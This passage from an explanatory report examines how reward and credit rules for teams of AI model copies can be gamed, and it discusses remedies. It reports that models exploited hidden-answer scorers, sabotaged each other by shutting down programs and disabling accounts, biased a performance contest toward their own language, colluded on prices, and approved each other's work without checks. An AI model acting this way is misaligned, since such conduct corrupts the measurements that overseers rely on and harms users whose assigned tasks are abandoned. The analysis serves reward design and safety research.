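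Overlapping information helps only if the instance that receives it compares the reports. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an instance chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an instance that compared them could eventually catch the liar contradicting the others. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% with the same overlap available.

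A check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment avoids the problem of shared errors. When Carlini's instances compiled part of the Linux kernel with GCC, they could locate their own compiler's mistakes because GCC didn't make the same ones. Suppose an instance's work is wrong 10% of the time, an undetected error costs 30 and a check costs 1. The check is worth running if it catches more than a third of the errors. A test that catches 80% of them saves 2.4 on average, but a second copy that catches only 20% saves 0.6, which is less than it costs.

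Reward rules that discourage duplication can also discourage useful checks, since a check that confirms a result covers nothing new. A designer can avoid this by listing the check as a separate task and valuing it at the losses it is expected to prevent (2.4 for the test in this example).

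## Gaming the credit, collusion and sabotage

An instance rewarded for checking work can collect the credit without checking anything. Every reward rule leaves some gap between what it measures and what the designer wants, and an instance can exploit that gap without planning to. Training reinforces whatever behavior scored well, so a model can learn exploits that nobody taught it.

### Credit without contribution

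Rules that reward novelty encourage trivial variations. In one mild observed case, a model trained with a bonus for different first tokens wrote two solutions that opened differently but relied on the same equation. Credit based on contribution is less vulnerable to this. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) considers a player who submits its work under several names and alters each copy slightly to avoid detection. If an altered copy adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the result once another copy is present, altering the copies raises the player's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ per copy compared with submitting exact copies.

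Rules that reward each item separately give an instance a reason to split one finding into several. A fixed reward per bug report obviously does this, but Shapley values can too. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two contributors, A and B, whose parts are worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A submits its part as two pieces under different names, and the job needs both, there appear to be three indispensable contributors with 1/3 each, and A receives 2/3. With ten pieces, A would receive 10/11.

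No experiment seems to have shown language models splitting up findings to earn more credit, but Zhang describes two similar behaviors. Models write longer messages when a judge scores each message, and they make redundant calls when tool calls earn a reward. Bonuses for parallel work similarly encourage models to start subagents for show and run redundant threads.

If every task on a list earns the same reward, instances have an incentive to claim the easy ones first. Cursor's agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts, apparently without any reward for doing so. Equal rewards would strengthen that tendency.

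An instance can gain by withholding results if the rules cut its credit when a teammate makes the same find. Suppose it is sure of a find worth 1 and has a clue that would lead a teammate to the same find half the time. Sharing the clue cuts its expected credit to 0.75 with equal shares and to 0.5 under the exclusive rule. So far, it is only a prediction that instances will withhold clues for this reason. Most of the models in Anthropic's group-decision tasks made poor use of facts that only one member knew, but they had nothing to gain by withholding them.

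An instance is rewarded for copying if duplicates earn a share of the credit, and for doing nothing if every instance receives the team score. Zhang lists free-riding among the problems reported in published work.

### One instance under two names

If two instances make the same discovery, worth 1, and split the credit by Shapley value, each earns 1/2. If one of them registers twice and submits the discovery under both names, there appear to be three contributors. Each name then earns 1/3, so the instance with two names collects 2/3. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives this example, with two sellers of identical data, to show that Shapley values are inadequate for goods that people can copy freely.

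An instance that registers under $m$ names against one honest instance receives total credit of $m/(m+1)$. Han and colleagues prove a general version for work with diminishing returns. Extra names never lower a player's total Shapley value, and as their number grows, the total approaches what the player's work would be worth alone, which is 1 here. The first extra name adds the most. If both instances register under equally many names, each gets 1/2 again, and the designer has more submissions to score.

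*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found the same pattern with a trained classifier. As one party added copies of its data, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. In this experiment, as in Burnat and Davidson's, the researchers made the copies themselves, so neither shows a model discovering the strategy.

A developer who starts every instance can prevent it by keeping a list of sessions and giving credit per session. That is harder when outsiders run the instances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only around 17,000 people behind them, about one for every 90 agents.

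Crediting each name with its marginal contribution removes the gain from submitting the same work under a second name. Deleting any one of the identical submissions leaves the team score unchanged, so every name earns 0. But this rule lets one instance destroy another's credit. Suppose instance A alone makes the find and earns 1, while instance B does nothing and earns 0. If B resubmits A's find, both earn 0. B loses nothing, and it gains if the training algorithm subtracts the team's average reward, as GRPO does within a group of attempts. B's credit then rises from −0.5 to 0, while A's falls from +0.5 to 0.

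Whether this works depends on how the designer estimates the score without A. If the designer deletes A's submission, B's copy remains, so A appears to have added nothing. If the designer reruns the team without A, B has nothing to copy, so the score falls to 0 and A keeps its credit of 1.

Blocking a rival works in a similar way. Suppose instances A and B have made the same find, and B deletes A's version. If credit is based on the team's submissions, B now gets credit because the team's score depends on its copy. But B still gets no credit if the task is rerun without it, since A then makes the find undisturbed. The table shows how much B's own reward rises under each rule.

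| Rule | B submits a shared find twice | B copies A's find | B deletes A's version of a shared find |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapley value of the submissions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marginal contribution, by deleting submissions | 0 | 0 (A loses 1) | 1.00 |
| Marginal contribution, by rerunning the team | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Team score paid to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using Shapley credit to train teams of language models. They argue that an agent earns almost nothing by duplicating another's work and can't increase its share through sabotage. Their method replays the run with some agents removed, so in these examples a copier does earn nothing and a saboteur gains nothing. But two instances that make the same discovery independently still earn 1/2 each, and this kind of duplication is more common among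 copies of a model. The proposal is theoretical, and Yang and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

### Credit rules that resist extra names

A designer who can't rerun the team or verify identities can choose a credit formula that doesn't reward an instance for using extra names. Han and colleagues prove that the *Banzhaf value* is one such formula. It averages an instance's marginal contribution over every possible group of the others, giving each group equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives each group *size* equal weight. They also construct a "robust Shapley value" that gives less weight to contributions to small groups, where copies gain the most credit.

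*A Marketplace for Data* takes another approach and multiplies each Shapley value by a penalty for similarity,

$$e^{-\lambda\sum_j s_j},$$

where $s_j$ is the similarity to submission $j$, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies these rules to the find worth 1, with $\lambda=1$.

| Rule | Each of two honest instances | Instance that registers twice | Its honest teammate | Total paid after the second registration |
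|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapley | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Robust Shapley | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Similarity penalty | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

All three alternatives remove the gain, but they leave the honest teammate worse off than the Shapley value does. With the Banzhaf value, a second registration leaves the cheat's credit unchanged and halves the teammate's.

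*A Marketplace for Data* proves that if identities are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full value and resist copies. Suppose two instances submit identical finds and earn 1/2 each. If one of them submits its find again under a second name, the rule can pay at most 1/4 for each of the three finds, or that instance would gain from the copy. Three honest instances look the same as two instances with three names, so they would also get only 3/4 between them. Each further name must at least halve the payment per find. The Banzhaf value pays the most that this allows, and with ten honest instances the total is 2% of the find's value.

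Low credit for a crowded task does little harm when the goal is to divide labor, because it sends instances to other tasks. One of the rules for overlapping tasks, Gairing's rule with a cutoff, already discourages instances from registering under extra names. An instance alone on a task would lower its total credit from 1 to 0.8 by registering twice, and one of two instances on a task would get 0.4 either way.

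None of these formulas prevents an instance from copying a teammate. Under the Banzhaf value, a copier still gets half the credit for the teammate's find.

Burnat and Davidson group similar submissions and credit each group once. In their simulation, eight providers supplied data for a classifier. When one provider spread duplicated data over several accounts, ordinary Shapley values gave it 1.74 times its honest share of the credit. Crediting groups reduced this to 0.96. But when a provider split its data among three accounts without copying any, there were no similar submissions to group, and it received 1.61 times its honest share.

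A looser definition of similarity raised the gain from such splits to 1.84, because it put unrelated providers in the same group. If an honest account is grouped with a cheat's three accounts and all four split the credit equally, the cheat gets 3/4 of it. Introducing wrong merges at a rate of 40% raised the cheat's gain to 2.46, higher than with no protection.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of split a "shell company attack" in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. Their method calculates a Shapley value for each item of data and credits each owner with the sum for its items, so dividing the same items among more owners doesn't change the total credit. This works for a fixed list of items, such as known bugs, but not if an instance can add copies to the list or decide how many items its own work counts as.

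Similarity also can't show whether work was copied. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that identical reports can come from independent observations, while very different reports can be reworkings of one. If two instances report that a test fails, the second report is useful confirmation only if that instance ran the test itself instead of copying the first report. A developer can check this in each instance's tool-call logs, but a data market usually has no such record.

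### How automated researchers exploited their score

The nine copies of Claude that worked on training a strong model with a weak teacher had no credit formula to game, but they did have a score. A remote program that held the correct answers returned it each time they submitted predictions. Wen and colleagues found several kinds of exploit:

- On math problems, a copy noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, which let it do well without learning anything from the weak teacher.
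- On coding problems, copies ran the programs they were supposed to judge.
- Some tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- Some used changes in the score to work out the hidden answers to individual questions.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. They changed the setup to prevent some of them, and the copies found others.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the copies budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same exploits appeared. Part of the reason is statistical. If luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 1,000 tries is on average about 6.5 points too high, the best of 100 about 5 and the best of ten about 3. Cutting submissions from 1,000 to ten therefore removes only about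 half of the inflation.

When instances are credited individually, one such exploit can take credit away from all the others. Suppose each instance earns the amount by which it raises the team's best recorded score. If one reports an inflated score of 0.90, another that then raises the true best score from 0.70 to 0.80 earns nothing. Instances that read the inflated result on a shared forum may also drop better ideas to build on it.

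### Collusion and sabotage between copies

Instances can also distort a reward together. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resold it, each trying to maximize its own profit. In the standard theory of such markets, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. If two sellers both charge 14 and split the customers evenly, each earns 4 per sale on half the customers, but one that charges 13.99 gets every customer and earns 3.99 per sale.

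With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. Copies of one model might also choose the same price without meaning to cooperate, because they reason alike. Customers are no better off in that case, and cutting off messages doesn't prevent it, because the copies still reason alike.

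Similarity doesn't always help the agents either. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The agents all betrayed one another at the same time, even though they could communicate.

In Anthropic's other experiment, three instances of one model had conflicting goals. Each had instructions to rewrite the same Python server program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

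All the models quickly assumed that the other instances were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own code. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one instance won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict was never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

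Episodes that end in a truce can still include sabotage. In some, an instance of Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 instances agreed to a truce that included a performance contest between the languages. The instance working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, while reminding itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The others accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had assigned. Instances that help choose how to measure contribution could bias their own credit in the same way.

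Neither experiment tested credit for contribution. The sellers had no team score, and no reward rule could have satisfied three users who each wanted a different language. Instances on one team usually work toward the same result, so they would probably sabotage each other less often than these experiments suggest. But the experiments do show that having the same weights doesn't make copies treat each other as allies.

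### Mutual approval, taking turns and blocking

The best evidence of collusion over the quality of work comes from an experiment by Shi and colleagues, described in *PROVE* (2026), in which two agents repeatedly review each other's work. Each agent is supposed to check a log before accepting the other's work, but a communication limit prevents the log from being sent. Across ten models, the agents began accepting work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

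Accurate feedback encouraged blind acceptance. After each verdict, the agents learned whether the work had been correct, and it was correct 87% of the time. An agent that followed the rule and rejected unchecked work therefore learned that its verdict was wrong 87% of the time. If a correct verdict earns 1 point, blind acceptance earns 0.87 on average and rejection earns 0.13. To make rejection the better choice, the penalty for accepting faulty work would have to be almost six times the reward for a correct verdict.

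Collusion may also be hard to undo. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which used models including GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reports that collusion persisted after the researchers removed the incentive and replaced the partner. According to *PROVE*, restricting agents' memory of earlier rounds reduces collusion but also makes them less useful on long tasks. *PROVE* instead trains agents to base their verdicts on verified evidence. On ten test sequences left out of training, this reduced collusion with no detectable change in how often agents completed their tasks.

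Assigning reviewers at random can break up an agreement between particular instances. If three instances in a pool of ten agree to approve each other's work, a random reviewer of one member's work is another member 22% of the time. In a pool of 100, this falls to 2%. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a simulation of peer review in which reviews determine who may take part, finds that letting reviewers bid for what they review defeats this protection. It also finds that collusion and sabotage reinforce each other. Random assignment doesn't help if every instance has learned to approve work without checking it, because they don't need an agreement to be lenient.

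Taking turns is less of a problem. Under the exclusive rule in the two-bug game, instances that choose independently earn an average of 0.375 each. If they agree to alternate on the larger bug, they average 0.8 each and the owner gets both bugs fixed, so the designer would welcome this collusion. Taking turns becomes harmful when the payment depends on competition, as in an auction. Bidders who take turns can each win with a bid close to zero, as agents without a rival did in Gemp and colleagues' simulated market. A bounty that rises while a task is unclaimed has a similar weakness, because instances can agree to wait for a higher payment.

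The incentive to block other instances is strongest under the exclusive rule, where the absence of a rival can raise an instance's reward from 0 to 1. An instance can block others without attacking anything, by claiming several tasks at once and working on them slowly. Cursor's agents blocked each other by holding a shared lock too long, though apparently by mistake. No one has yet tested whether instances block each other more when a credit rule rewards it.

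### Remedies

An arbiter with no stake in the outcome removes the motive for mutual approval. Anthropic used one in its search for security flaws, but made no comparison without it, so its effect is unknown. If the arbiter runs on the same model as the reviewers, it may share their mistakes. Zhang warns that when training uses a judge from the same model family, the judge and the model can drift together until the judge's score means little. A proof checker or test program avoids this, but only for work that a program can check.

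Hidden tests catch exploits that raise a score without improving the method. Wen and colleagues scored their copies partly on data from different sources, but tricks specific to the math and coding data still worked there, so they recommend testing the final ideas on entirely new datasets. Their best method passed such a test, but another method failed on coding. But every score returned to the instances reveals something about the test, so they must not see hidden test scores while they are still improving their work.

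A public log of claims and results shows who submitted a result first, which removes the reward for copying it later. The claim systems in the compiler and theorem-proving projects show that such logs can work with 16 or even 1,000 instances, but those instances weren't competing for credit. Competing instances might claim tasks they don't intend to start, which an expiry time on each claim would limit. A log can also help instances collude, since the sellers in Anthropic's market needed only a public list of prices to do so. Hiding the log isn't a good solution, because instances that can't see each other's claims go back to duplicating work.

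Adding the team score to each instance's reward makes sabotage costly to the saboteur, but only if the sabotage hurts the team. Let a fraction $w$ of the reward come from the team score and the rest from individual credit. Suppose blocking a rival raises an instance's individual credit by $g$ and lowers the team score by $s$. Blocking doesn't pay if

$$w\,s>(1-w)\,g.$$

If an instance gains 1 in individual credit by blocking a rival and destroys other work worth 0.3 to the team, the team score has to make up more than 77% of the reward to deter it. SHARP weights the team score and individual credit equally, which would deter sabotage only when the team loses more than the saboteur gains. Its experiments measured accuracy, not sabotage. If the rival's work was a pure duplicate, blocking it doesn't lower the team score, so the saboteur still gains under any mixture of the two.

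Rewarding instances only for the team score removes the incentive to copy, block others or use extra names. Instances can still sit idle, and the noise that individual credit was meant to reduce returns. That noise is often smaller for copies that share weights, so a developer who trains them can often avoid most of these problems by not dividing the credit.
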